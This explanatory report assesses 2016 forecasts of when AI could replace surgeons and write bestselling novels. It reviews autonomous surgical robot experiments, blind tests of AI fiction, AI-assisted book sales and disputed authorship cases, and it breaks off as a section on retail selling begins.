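No AI system can yet do a surgeon's job, and the most advanced experiments cover only short parts of common operations. In 2025 a robot clipped and cut the artery and duct of eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs. In 2026 another robot removed the appendix from three live rabbits, but it was in control for about half a minute at most, and a surgeon told it when to start each stage. The forecast date of 2053 is still 27 years away, so neither result can confirm or refute the forecast.

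### What the job includes

When a patient has gallstones, the surgeon first has to decide whether the stones explain the pain and whether the patient is fit enough for an operation, then study the scans and plan the approach. During the operation, the surgeon closes and cuts the artery and the duct that lead to the gallbladder, frees it from the liver, and takes it out. The organs move as the patient breathes, change shape when touched, and bleed. If an artery tears, the surgeon has to find the source under a pool of blood and may have to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. A fever three days later might mean bile is leaking, and the surgeon must then decide whether to operate again.

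Nearly all research on autonomous surgery is about moving instruments during a planned operation. The decisions before and after the operation depend on conversations, scans and records, which are closer to what language models already handle. But a system that was good at both would still have to combine them, because a surgeon who finds an unexpected bleed has to decide what to do and do it within seconds.

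### How much hospital robots do by themselves

Researchers rank surgical robots on a scale of autonomy. For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened almost 38,000 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated each robot on a five-level version of the scale. The table shows how many robots they placed at each level. Its definitions of the top two levels come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review.

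| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | 42 | The da Vinci, for many kinds of keyhole surgery |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for new hips and knees |
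| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | – |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | – |

"Robotic surgery" in a hospital therefore nearly always means that a surgeon sits at a console and steers the robot. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, and they decided where to cut in all of them. Surgeons also steer the robots in some experiments that look futuristic. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that humanoid robots, controlled remotely by surgeons, stood at the operating table and removed gallbladders from live pigs.

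The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Bone is rigid, so once the surgeon has lined up the patient with the scan, the robot can follow a fixed plan. This kind of autonomy needs little AI. Makers had told the FDA about machine-learning features in only two of the 49 robots, and those features helped with tasks such as steering the camera and measuring distances.

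Experts also disagree about what the levels mean. *Surgery 4.0*, another 2026 review, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine removes the tissue itself once the surgeon has set it up. But *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* finds no examples at level 4. A high level is also weak evidence that a robot is close to being a surgeon, since a robot can reach one by doing a single narrow job independently.

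### Three experiments on soft tissue

The experiments that matter most for the forecast involve soft tissue, where a fixed plan soon goes out of date.

| | STAR (2022) | SRT-H (2025) | Rabbit appendectomy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sew two ends of bowel together | Clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery | Grasp, lift and cut off the appendix |
| Tested on | Four live pigs | Eight gallbladders from dead pigs | Four live rabbits |
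| Basis | Planning software and markers on the tissue | About 17 hours of recordings from 34 other organs | 135 minutes of recordings from four other rabbits |
| Result | About 66% of stitches right at the first attempt | All 17 steps completed on all eight organs | Completed in three of the four |
| Human help | Approved the plan | Changed tools and loaded clips | Placed the instruments and chose each stage |

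The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) came from the laboratory of Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University. It tracked fluorescent markers on the bowel with a special camera, its software planned where the stitches should go, and a person approved the plan before it began to sew. It did not learn from recorded operations. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did. Yet *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that 66.28% of its stitches were right first time. STAR also depended on careful preparation, and Krieger compared it to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route, as the Portuguese newspaper Observador reported in *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025).

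### How SRT-H turns pictures and words into movements

Krieger's group wanted its next system to work without the map. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy recorded human actions. The name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots.

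People first steered a da Vinci robot through the 17 steps repeatedly on pig organs. The team recorded the view from the endoscope (a camera inserted through a small tube), the views from two more cameras on the robot's wrists, and the position, rotation and grip of each arm, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The system needed the arm data as well as the videos to learn exactly how the arms moved in response to each picture, though Observador and others wrote that the robot learned by watching videos.

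The team cut the recordings into about 16,000 short sequences (18,000 according to the project's website) and labelled each with an instruction such as "grab gallbladder". They started some recordings with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, then showed how to recover from it. These recordings had labels such as "move right arm to the right".

SRT-H has two networks, which work in a loop:

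1. Every three seconds, the first network looks at the five latest endoscope images. It names the next step, judges whether the robot needs to correct itself, and if so chooses one of 18 kinds of correction.
2. The second network receives either the next step or the correction, together with the current images. It converts the words into numbers, combines them with the images and produces about two seconds of arm movements.
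3. The robot makes some of these movements, and the process repeats with new images.

The two networks communicate in ordinary language, so a surgeon can take the first network's place and say "move the left arm a bit to the left". This makes the robot easier to direct and its next move easier to understand before it happens.

In tests, the first network chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction 70% of the time. That was apparently good enough, probably because a poor correction seldom does much harm if another follows three seconds later. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per operation.

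Self-correction matters because small risks add up over a long operation. If a robot has a 99% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 17 is only 84% (0.99¹⁷). A robot that can notice a missed grasp and try again doesn't need to be nearly perfect at every attempt.

### What eight successes out of eight can show

SRT-H completed all eight operations without anyone having to take over. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%, because a robot that succeeds only 69% of the time would have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row.

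The headline of the ZME Science article also exaggerates what the robot did. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), a radio interview, Krieger divided gallbladder surgery into three large parts, and SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting. People changed its tools and loaded its clips, but that shouldn't count against it, since a nurse normally does this for a human surgeon. The bigger limitation is that the organs were dead, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing.

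The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said his team had run it slowly so that they could step in if something went wrong. They compared it with only one surgeon, and they altered the instruments for this test so that neither clipped or cut anything. The comparison therefore covers only how efficiently they moved, not the quality of their surgery.

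### From dead organs to live rabbits

A learned system has since worked on living animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, fitted small sensors to the hand-held instruments that most keyhole surgeons use. A surgeon used these to practise removing the appendix in four live rabbits. The team discarded faulty recordings, trained a system on the remaining 849 attempts, and gave it control of two robot arms to work on four other rabbits.

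The learned system completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the learned system had moved, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently healthy a week later. Yee and colleagues believe no learned system had previously used this kind of cutting instrument in a live animal.

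The robot performed only part of the appendectomy, which took between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds. The surgeon had already inserted the instruments and moved them to a suitable starting position. The recorded human attempts averaged about ten seconds. The robot was slower partly because its controller limited its speed. The comparison is rough because many of the human attempts were rehearsals without a real cut.

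The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which of four stages the operation had reached. The team had built software to identify the stage from the video, but with the endoscope used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. The corresponding part of SRT-H was 97% accurate, but it was tested on organs and cameras much like those in its training data. A surgeon can easily tell what stage an operation has reached, even with a different camera.

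Yee and colleagues also tested whether training their system on dead rabbits helped it with live ones. This reduced its errors when they used a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used half or all of them. This suggests that dead tissue is a limited substitute for living tissue, so SRT-H's success may not fully carry over to a live pig.

In simulations, the researchers also compared versions of the system that differed in how much of the image-processing network had been retrained. Versions with more retraining matched the recorded human movements more closely but were more dangerous. The share of attempts in which an instrument pushed or strayed too far rose from 6% to 69%. A robot that copies surgeons well on average can still go badly wrong once a small error takes it somewhere the surgeons never went. Developers therefore can't judge safety from recordings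 alone and also have to test the robot as it operates.

### Blood, unusual anatomy and too little data

Kim and colleagues report on the *SRT-H* (2025) website that SRT-H performed well with red dye in place of blood, although it had not seen the dye in training. The dye tested whether a change of colour would confuse the robot. Real bleeding is much harder to handle, because the blood keeps coming, hides the anatomy and forces the surgeon to change the plan.

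Unusual anatomy is also difficult, because a system that learns by imitation needs examples. If one patient in 200 had a particular arrangement of ducts and arteries, a training set of 34 organs would have an 84% chance of containing no example of it. Surgeons also meet rare variations for the first time, but they have studied anatomy, can reason about what an unfamiliar structure might be, and can stop and call a colleague.

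In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness. They used 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder to train robots to cut the duct or artery, then added 700 clips from recordings of surgery on real tissue. They tested three types of network, with 20 attempts in each setting. On removed organs with normal anatomy, the extra clips raised the average success rate by 41.7 percentage points. When the duct and artery had swapped places, or connective tissue still partly covered them, the gain was 23.3 points. Without the clips, the robots often targeted the wrong tube.

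More practice on artificial tissue was no substitute for the real clips. Doubling the number of artificial demonstrations of a simpler task, picking up a needle, made the robots slightly better on the practice pad but worse on animal tissue. Even with the real clips, Chen and colleagues say, success rates on real tissue still had a lot of room to improve.

Surgical videos are plentiful, but few come with a record of how the instruments moved. Regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from collecting such records in hospitals. Chen and colleagues worked around this by having software estimate the movements from the video, with average position errors of 6.3 mm for one instrument and 9.5 mm for another. Because these estimates were unreliable, they gave them half the weight in training:

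total error = error on artificial tissue + 0.5 × error on video clips

The estimated movements still helped a lot. In the needle task, the clips improved success on animal tissue by an average of 16.7 points with them and only 2.5 points without them.

The shortage of data may ease. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) draws on a public dataset that now includes 99 human gallbladder operations, along with the movements of the surgeon's hand controls. The sensors that Yee and colleagues built could in principle record ordinary keyhole surgery, which is much more common than robotic surgery. But most operations go well, so the recordings would contain few of the emergencies that a robot most needs to learn from.

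Even simpler jobs in the operating room aren't solved. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a system that moves a surgical camera in response to spoken instructions. In ten trials of each instruction on a practice model, it succeeded every time at focusing, showing an overview and stopping. It found and followed the tip of an instrument in eight trials, and levelled the picture in only five. One cause of the failures was that the system used only the current image, so it had no record of where it had already looked.

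### What developers and surgeons expect

The boldest prediction comes from Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots. In April 2025 he wrote on X that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best surgeons within about five, or by about 2030. That leaves less than four years for robots to go from half a minute of surgery on a rabbit to outperforming the best human surgeons.

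Researchers who build these systems are optimistic about the technology but more cautious about the timing. Kim called surgical autonomy "demonstrably viable" in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, but didn't say when patients would benefit. In July 2025, Krieger told Science Friday that robots might take over suction and holding tissue "over the next few years", much as cars have gained automatic braking and parking. He thought it would be "a while" before hospitals used them for procedures such as gallbladder removal. He also said a surgeon should always supervise and his goal was not to replace surgeons.

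Krieger said his next step was a study in live pigs, followed by a first study in people. *SurgVIL*, a paper he co-wrote that appeared 13 months later, still used artificial and removed organs. His team may be working on the pig study in parallel, but each of these steps takes years.

Sceptics emphasise that anatomy varies and moves. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article from 2021, compares the robot to a car and the patient's body to the road. It argues that fully autonomous surgery will take very long, perhaps longer than anyone estimates, because the road is different in each patient and keeps moving. It also says that researchers had so far concentrated almost entirely on the robot. SRT-H has weakened this argument a little, because it handled eight organs it had not encountered before. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* makes a similar case about the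 chest, where the lungs move constantly and a slip could open one of the body's largest blood vessels. Neither article gives a year, so their predictions cannot be proved wrong.

Surgeons seem to expect AI to arrive soon, but not to replace them. *Surgeons Awareness, Expectations, and Involvement with Artificial Intelligence* (Arboit, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 496 doctors in 2021 and 148 in 2024, most of them surgeons.

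| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI to become part of surgery within five years | 32.1% | 55.4% |
| Interest in automated surgery (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| Interest in AI for administrative tasks (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.61 |

In both years, about 14% of respondents worried about losing their jobs. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably made people think of AI as a tool for writing reports rather than performing surgery. But the change in opinion may be partly due to who answered, because the organisers found most of the first group through a webinar about AI and surgery, and the second through a surgical conference.

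The five years that the 2021 respondents had in mind end in 2026. Whether the optimistic third were right depends on what counts as part of surgery. Some operating rooms have used software that recognises anatomy on a screen since before the second survey, but Arboit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on surgical practice. The survey question wasn't about robots that operate alone, so the answers can't be read as forecasts of that.

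### Trials, regulators and liability

So far, the FDA has treated all surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Of the 49 in the review by Lee and colleagues, 44 reached the market after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to older devices. Only 19 had published data from clinical testing in their records. The five robots with no suitable predecessor went through a separate risk assessment. This system works tolerably well as long as a surgeon reviews what the robot is about to do and takes responsibility for it.

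With a robot at level 4 or 5, that surgeon would no longer make the decisions. Lee and colleagues expect the FDA might class such robots as high-risk, which would make approval slower and more expensive. A machine that decides how to operate may also be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. If such a robot injured a patient, it is unclear whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the supervising doctor would be liable.

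These obstacles affect when we could know whether the forecast is true, but not whether it is true, since the survey was about capability and not use. Showing that a robot is better than surgeons requires testing it on many people. Suppose that surgeons seriously injure one patient in 200 during a certain kind of operation. By the same arithmetic as for driverless trucks, a robot would need to perform about 600 of these operations in a row without such an injury before we could be 95% confident that it was safer. That figure covers only one kind of operation, and surgeons perform hundreds.

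### Is 2053 too early or too late?

In the 2016 forecast, the median answers from respondents who named years were a 10% chance that surgery would be fully automatable by 2026, 50% by 2046 and 90% by 2066. The first of those dates has arrived and surgery is not fully automatable, but this is hardly a failure of the forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

The lack of a robot surgeon in 2026 should push the forecast back by only two or three years. Someone who held exactly those views in 2016 can now rule out the first 10% of the probability. Half of the remaining 90% is 45%, so the new even chance falls where the old curve reaches 10% + 45% = 55%. That is around 2048 or 2049 if we draw a straight line between the median answers. The delay is small compared with the 15-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and in Europe.

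Experiments so far make a date before 2030 look very unlikely, because no learned system has yet completed a whole operation on a live animal, let alone dealt with a serious complication. They don't yet show whether the forecast of 2053 is too early or too late. From 2022 to 2026, researchers went from a robot that needed markers on the tissue to robots that learned from recordings and adjusted to new organs. If the main obstacle is lack of data, progress could be fast once hospitals record thousands of operations, and 2053 would be too late. If the main obstacle is the rare emergency, more recordings of routine surgery will help much less, and machines might perform most of an ordinary operation for decades before they can do the whole job. The results most likely to settle this would come from robots that face real bleeding and abnormal anatomy in live animals without a surgeon choosing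 the next step.

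## Can AI write a bestselling book?

AI can now write a page of fiction that many readers prefer to a page by a trained writer. Nobody has yet shown that it can produce a whole novel of bestseller quality without people to plan and edit it, though a few novels that apparently contain a lot of AI text have sold very well. In 2016, experts predicted that AI would be able to write a bestseller by 2049 and replace surgeons by 2053. Those dates are only four years apart, but AI is now much closer to writing a bestseller than to replacing surgeons.

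### What it takes to reach the list

The *New York Times* compiles its bestseller lists each week from confidential sales reports by bookshops and online retailers, and adjusts the figures by a method it doesn't fully disclose. Some very popular books can't qualify. For example, the paper doesn't track e-books sold by only one retailer. Authors who put an e-book in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, must agree not to sell it elsewhere, so many self-published romances and thrillers can't reach the list through their e-book sales.

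Fame and publicity also matter. According to Publishers Weekly's *In Clubland* (2025), Taylor Jenkins Reid's novel *Atmosphere* entered the magazine's hardback chart at number one after two book clubs chose it, including one run by the television programme *Good Morning America*. Reid already had a large following, whereas an unknown author might sell only a few hundred copies of an equally good novel.

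The 2016 survey required only that AI write a novel or short story "good enough" to make the bestseller list, even if the work never appeared there. There are three reasonable ways to judge whether AI has succeeded.

| What AI would have to produce | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prose that readers can't tell from a professional's, or prefer to it | Done for passages of up to 450 words |
| A complete novel that holds together and would satisfy readers of bestsellers | Not shown without human help |
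| A novel that actually appears on the list | No confirmed case, though one disputed book has topped a similar chart |

A complete novel is the fairest test. A good page is too little evidence, because much of the difficulty of writing a novel comes from its length, and whether a book actually makes the bestseller list depends too much on publicity. The question also allowed a short story, but single stories almost never make the list, so it is hard to know how good one would have to be.

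### Language models against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three language models. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing, most of them at leading American universities. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

Each passage had to imitate one of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, in at most 450 words. The writers and the models received the same instructions, which included 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. In one version of the test, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had only these instructions.

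In the other version, the researchers made a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on that author's complete works. They cut the books into extracts of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happened in each extract, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the author's words. They left out the passages they would use in the test.

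The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 readers with university degrees. They saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Judges | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
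| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned models themselves. The others follow from their odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it was. General readers' choices about the quality of the fine-tuned passages, for example, have an odds ratio of 5.42, but this doesn't mean that they chose AI five times as often. It is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one:

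(0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 5.4

These readers chose the AI passage a little more than twice as often as the human one.

Trained writers clearly preferred the human passages before the AI was fine-tuned, but narrowly preferred the AI passages afterward. General readers thought the AI passages were better written even without fine-tuning, and their opinion matters more here because they buy most bestsellers. But they hardly agreed with each other, so their preference for AI was a slight tendency across many different tastes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.12 on the quality of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers.

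*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what seems to be the same contest, this time with 131 general readers. These readers mostly explained their choices by clarity and flow, while the trained writers paid more attention to voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. Many of the writers doubted their own judgment after the researchers told them they had preferred AI passages.

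A blind quiz by the *New York Times* supports the same conclusion. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The participants weren't a random sample, and the result depends on which passages the newspaper picked.

### Experts used to prefer people

In earlier experiments, AI often did worse than human writers, especially when experts were the judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares several of these experiments. In one, literary critics ranked stories by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above stories by GPT-4. In another, human stories met far more of the criteria in a standard test of creativity than AI stories did. General readers rated AI writing more highly than experts did, and in one study they preferred AI poems to those of canonical poets such as Shakespeare. The models in these experiments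 are now old, but experts and the public disagreed in much the same way in the 2025 contest when the models were given only instructions.

The 2025 contest was also easier than writing fiction from nothing. The researchers took the events for each passage from a real page by the author being imitated and gave them in the instructions, so the models didn't have to invent a plot. The human writers had the same help, but they had to imitate someone else and might have written better in their own voices. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the striking results are based on 30 AI passages.

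Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But repeating the contest with 450-word passages would still provide little evidence about whether AI can sustain a novel.

### From a page to a whole novel

A novel of 100,000 words is as long as about 222 of these passages. Each may be good by itself and still clash with another. A character's dead brother may telephone in chapter 20, or a detective may forget a clue she found in chapter 3. The number of pairs of passages that could clash is

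222 × 221 / 2 = 24,531

If only one pair in 5,000 contained a contradiction, the book would have about five contradictions. Human novelists make such mistakes too, and readers forgive some of them. But a thriller fails if its solution contradicts its clues, even if the sentences are good.

Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't yet control plot, theme and quality across thousands of words without help, though they thought models eventually would. Their fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to write short extracts that made sense alone, so it could learn how an author writes sentences but not how the author prepares an ending 300 pages in advance.

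AI stories also tend to resemble each other. *StoryScope* (2026) compared the narrative choices in 51,336 AI stories, generated from 10,272 prompts, with those of human authors. Using these choices alone, a program could tell AI stories from human ones almost as well as when it also used style. Even if AI imitates an author's prose better, its plots may therefore remain just as recognisable. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites two other studies with similar results, one on the lack of variety in AI plots and another in which AI stories favoured stability over change.

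Similarity between a model's books may not matter much for a single bestseller, because a reader who buys one thriller doesn't see the 500 similar ones the model could have written. Repetition within the book is more of a problem. A reader who likes the first description of a frightened character's racing heart can be annoyed by page 50 if every frightened character gets the same description.

People who write novels with AI have developed ways around these problems. They often begin by asking the model for a chapter outline and a list of facts about each character. Then they generate one scene at a time, giving the model the outline, the list and a summary of the story so far. Later they use a model to look for contradictions and suggest changes. Entangled Text (2026), a company that sells AI writing software, offers guides to finding scenes that repeat each other and to using three models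 in turn to draft, criticize and rewrite.

Another option is to give the model the entire draft. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and several leading models can now take in many times that amount. The model can then check chapter 20 against chapter 3, though it may still miss a problem.

The survey's definition would allow these methods if software carried them out from start to finish. In practice a person usually chooses the premise, rejects weak scenes and decides when the book is finished, so it is hard to say how much of the result is the machine's work. Apparently nobody has published a blind test in which ordinary readers judge complete novels by current models against professionally published ones.

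### What sells on Amazon

Sales give indirect evidence about whole books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 genre novels, almost all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through Pangram, a program that estimates which parts of a text AI generated, and compared the results with daily sales.

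| Text flagged by Pangram | Share of books | Share of sales around launch | Share of the top-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

Books with more than 25% flagged text sold worse than average, but some did very well. As a group, they accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them. Readers seem willing to buy books that contain a lot of AI text, at least when they aren't told about it.

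Even this book's average sales, about 1,550 copies a week, would probably have been too low for a national chart. The second-best-selling new hardback novel sold 17,243 copies in one week of 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Fiction* (2025). The comparison is rough, since sales peak in some weeks and cheap e-books are easier to sell than hardbacks.

The sales study also can't show that AI wrote these books by itself. It counted any text that Pangram labelled as anything other than human-written, so a human draft that AI had heavily polished could count. A novel with 30% flagged text would be in the same group as one with 100%. Pangram also doesn't reveal who invented the plot or how many drafts a person threw away.

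The detector, Pangram, reportedly flags only 0.04% of human text as AI-written. But these errors may cluster, since Pangram could wrongly flag many chapters of the same book if the author's natural style resembles a language model's. It can also miss AI text, as it did with 97% of the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 contest. The market totals are more reliable than the classification of any single novel.

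Another result suggests that bestsellers don't need to be very original. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-selling books with a lot of AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-selling books with none, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been finalists for literary prizes. AI's tendency to recombine familiar language may hurt a book's chances of becoming a bestseller much less than its chances of winning a prize.

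### Disputed books and open admissions

*Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe, is the disputed case that matters most for the forecast because it has been a bestseller. Wolfe self-published it before Simon & Schuster bought it in a seven-figure, two-book deal, according to Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors. In August 2026 it topped the Publishers Weekly hardback fiction list carried by WTOP (2026).

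The previous month, *The Atlantic* had reported that the book showed signs of AI use, based partly on Chakrabarty's test with Pangram. Wolfe denies the allegation. *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Simon & Schuster says it stands by her and objects that detection tools produce false positives. Bransford (2026), who advises authors on publishing, called the *Atlantic* article "deeply irresponsible". Nobody has established that AI wrote any of the novel. Even if the allegation were true, it would not show that AI planned the story or wrote it without substantial human revision.

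Mia Ballard accepts that AI may have played a part in her horror novel *Shy Girl*, which she self-published in February 2025 and Hachette published in Britain that November. Hachette withdrew the book in March 2026 and cancelled the American edition, after Pangram's chief executive said the AI detector had flagged 78% of the text. Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* reports that Ballard denies using AI herself and says an acquaintance she hired as an editor used it. How much the editor changed is unknown. The book was popular for a self-published novel, but it was not a bestseller in Britain. Rowe's *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves* puts its print sales there at just under 1,900.

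The French-language novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was much more successful. It sold well and was due to appear in more than 20 countries. In October 2026 it dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's most famous literary prize, over allegations of AI use and plagiarism. In *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'*, Rivet (2026) reports that Orélien denied using AI but admitted past plagiarism. He later stopped gathering evidence that he had written the book himself. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition in November, citing undisclosed use of AI. The cancellation doesn't prove that he used AI, and how much of the text came from AI, if any, remains unknown.

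Suspicion of AI use can now be enough to end a book deal. In July 2026, 14 publishers bid for Jerry Falade's first crime novel, and the winner reportedly offered at least $2 million. His agents dropped him within six hours of the rumours starting, according to PYMNTS's *The Real Question Isn't Whether AI Wrote It*. They said they could not verify that he had written all of it. Falade denies the accusations. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, says she has drafts and handwritten notes to prove the work is hers, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. A winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize has faced similar accusations, which also remain unproven.

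Cases in which the writer admits using AI are more informative, but none shows that AI can write a bestseller by itself. A romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 AI-assisted novels in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 copies per title. Stephen Marche's short mystery *Death of an Author* (2023) consisted almost entirely of AI text, but he planned the story and chose what to keep. When Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, she said that about 5% of her novel came directly from ChatGPT.

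### Would readers buy a book by a machine?

Readers can prefer AI writing in a blind test and still refuse to buy a novel they know AI wrote. In a 2024 study of poetry, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested how this knowledge affects readers. They told one group that the poems were by humans, another that they were by AI, and a third nothing. The group told nothing tended to rate the AI poems higher than those of famous poets, but people gave poems lower ratings when they believed AI had written them.

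Findings about short poems may not hold for novels, which people choose partly because they like the author or want to discuss the book with friends. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their blind contest can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI writing if they knew AI wrote it. They add that a lower price might persuade some people to buy AI books anyway. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for one of the trained writers, though the $81 doesn't include the human work of turning the output into a publishable book.

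Recent scandals don't settle the question either. Orélien's sales reportedly slowed after the accusations, but the plagiarism claims may also have put readers off. *Daggermouth* was at number one after the *Atlantic* article, but many of its fans didn't believe the allegation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI and copyright, collected videos in which readers defended Wolfe and criticised the detector, so their loyalty doesn't show that they would accept a novel by AI.

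Readers' dislike of AI authors shouldn't count against AI in the 2016 forecast, because learning who wrote a text doesn't make it worse. The dislike matters more for the 2019 version, which required an actual, public success. An author who secretly used AI might make the bestseller list but would have good reasons not to say so. Coral Hart advises other authors to keep quiet about their use of AI.

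### How 2049 and 2034 look now

The 2016 survey's forecast of 2049 looks much too late. AI already writes short passages to the required standard, but it still has trouble with planning, memory and revision over a whole book. A leading laboratory could train one of its newest models on complete novels and have other models check and rewrite the drafts. This may already be enough to produce a bestseller within a year, which would meet the survey's definition of feasible. Nobody can confirm this, because no laboratory seems to have made a serious public attempt. The strongest reason for caution is that a model can get much better at writing individual pages without learning to construct a plot that makes a 400-page novel worth finishing.

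The 2019 survey's date of 2034 looks more reasonable, partly because its version of the question is harder. A machine-written novel would have to sell enough copies in a single week, and someone would have to show that AI wrote it. Publishers who fear a scandal may delay an openly machine-written bestseller for years after the writing is good enough. But curiosity could also sell the first one, and a successful author might admit that AI wrote their book. An AI-written novel will probably be good enough for the bestseller list well before 2034, and a confirmed one may appear there around that date.

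## Can AI take over retail selling by 2031?

AI probably won't be able to do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2031. It can already persuade people in writing better than skilled humans can, and machines have taken payments for years. But nobody has shown that a robot can do a shop assistant's physical work, and the best-known shop with an AI manager still employs people to greet customers, fill the shelves and watch for thieves.

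### What a retail salesperson does

The job title "retail salesperson" covers very different work. O*NET OnLine, a US government guide to occupations, puts car salesmen, sales clerks and customer assistants in one category. An archived version of its entry, *Retail Salespersons*, also includes bridal consultants. A machine that could sell phone chargers but not wedding dresses or used cars would automate only part of the occupation.

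The official list of tasks for retail salespeople includes greeting customers, finding out what they want, recommending products, helping customers find them, and explaining how to use and look after them. Roadtrip Nation, a careers site that draws on the official list, adds working out the price, taking payment and getting the goods ready. Shop work also involves handling returns and complaints and keeping the displays tidy.

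| Part of the job | What machines can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advising and persuading | Better than skilled humans in text conversations, but little tested face to face |
| Taking payment | Routine, though customers often do the scanning and staff sort out the problems |
| Handling stock | Narrow jobs only, such as refilling a drinks fridge |
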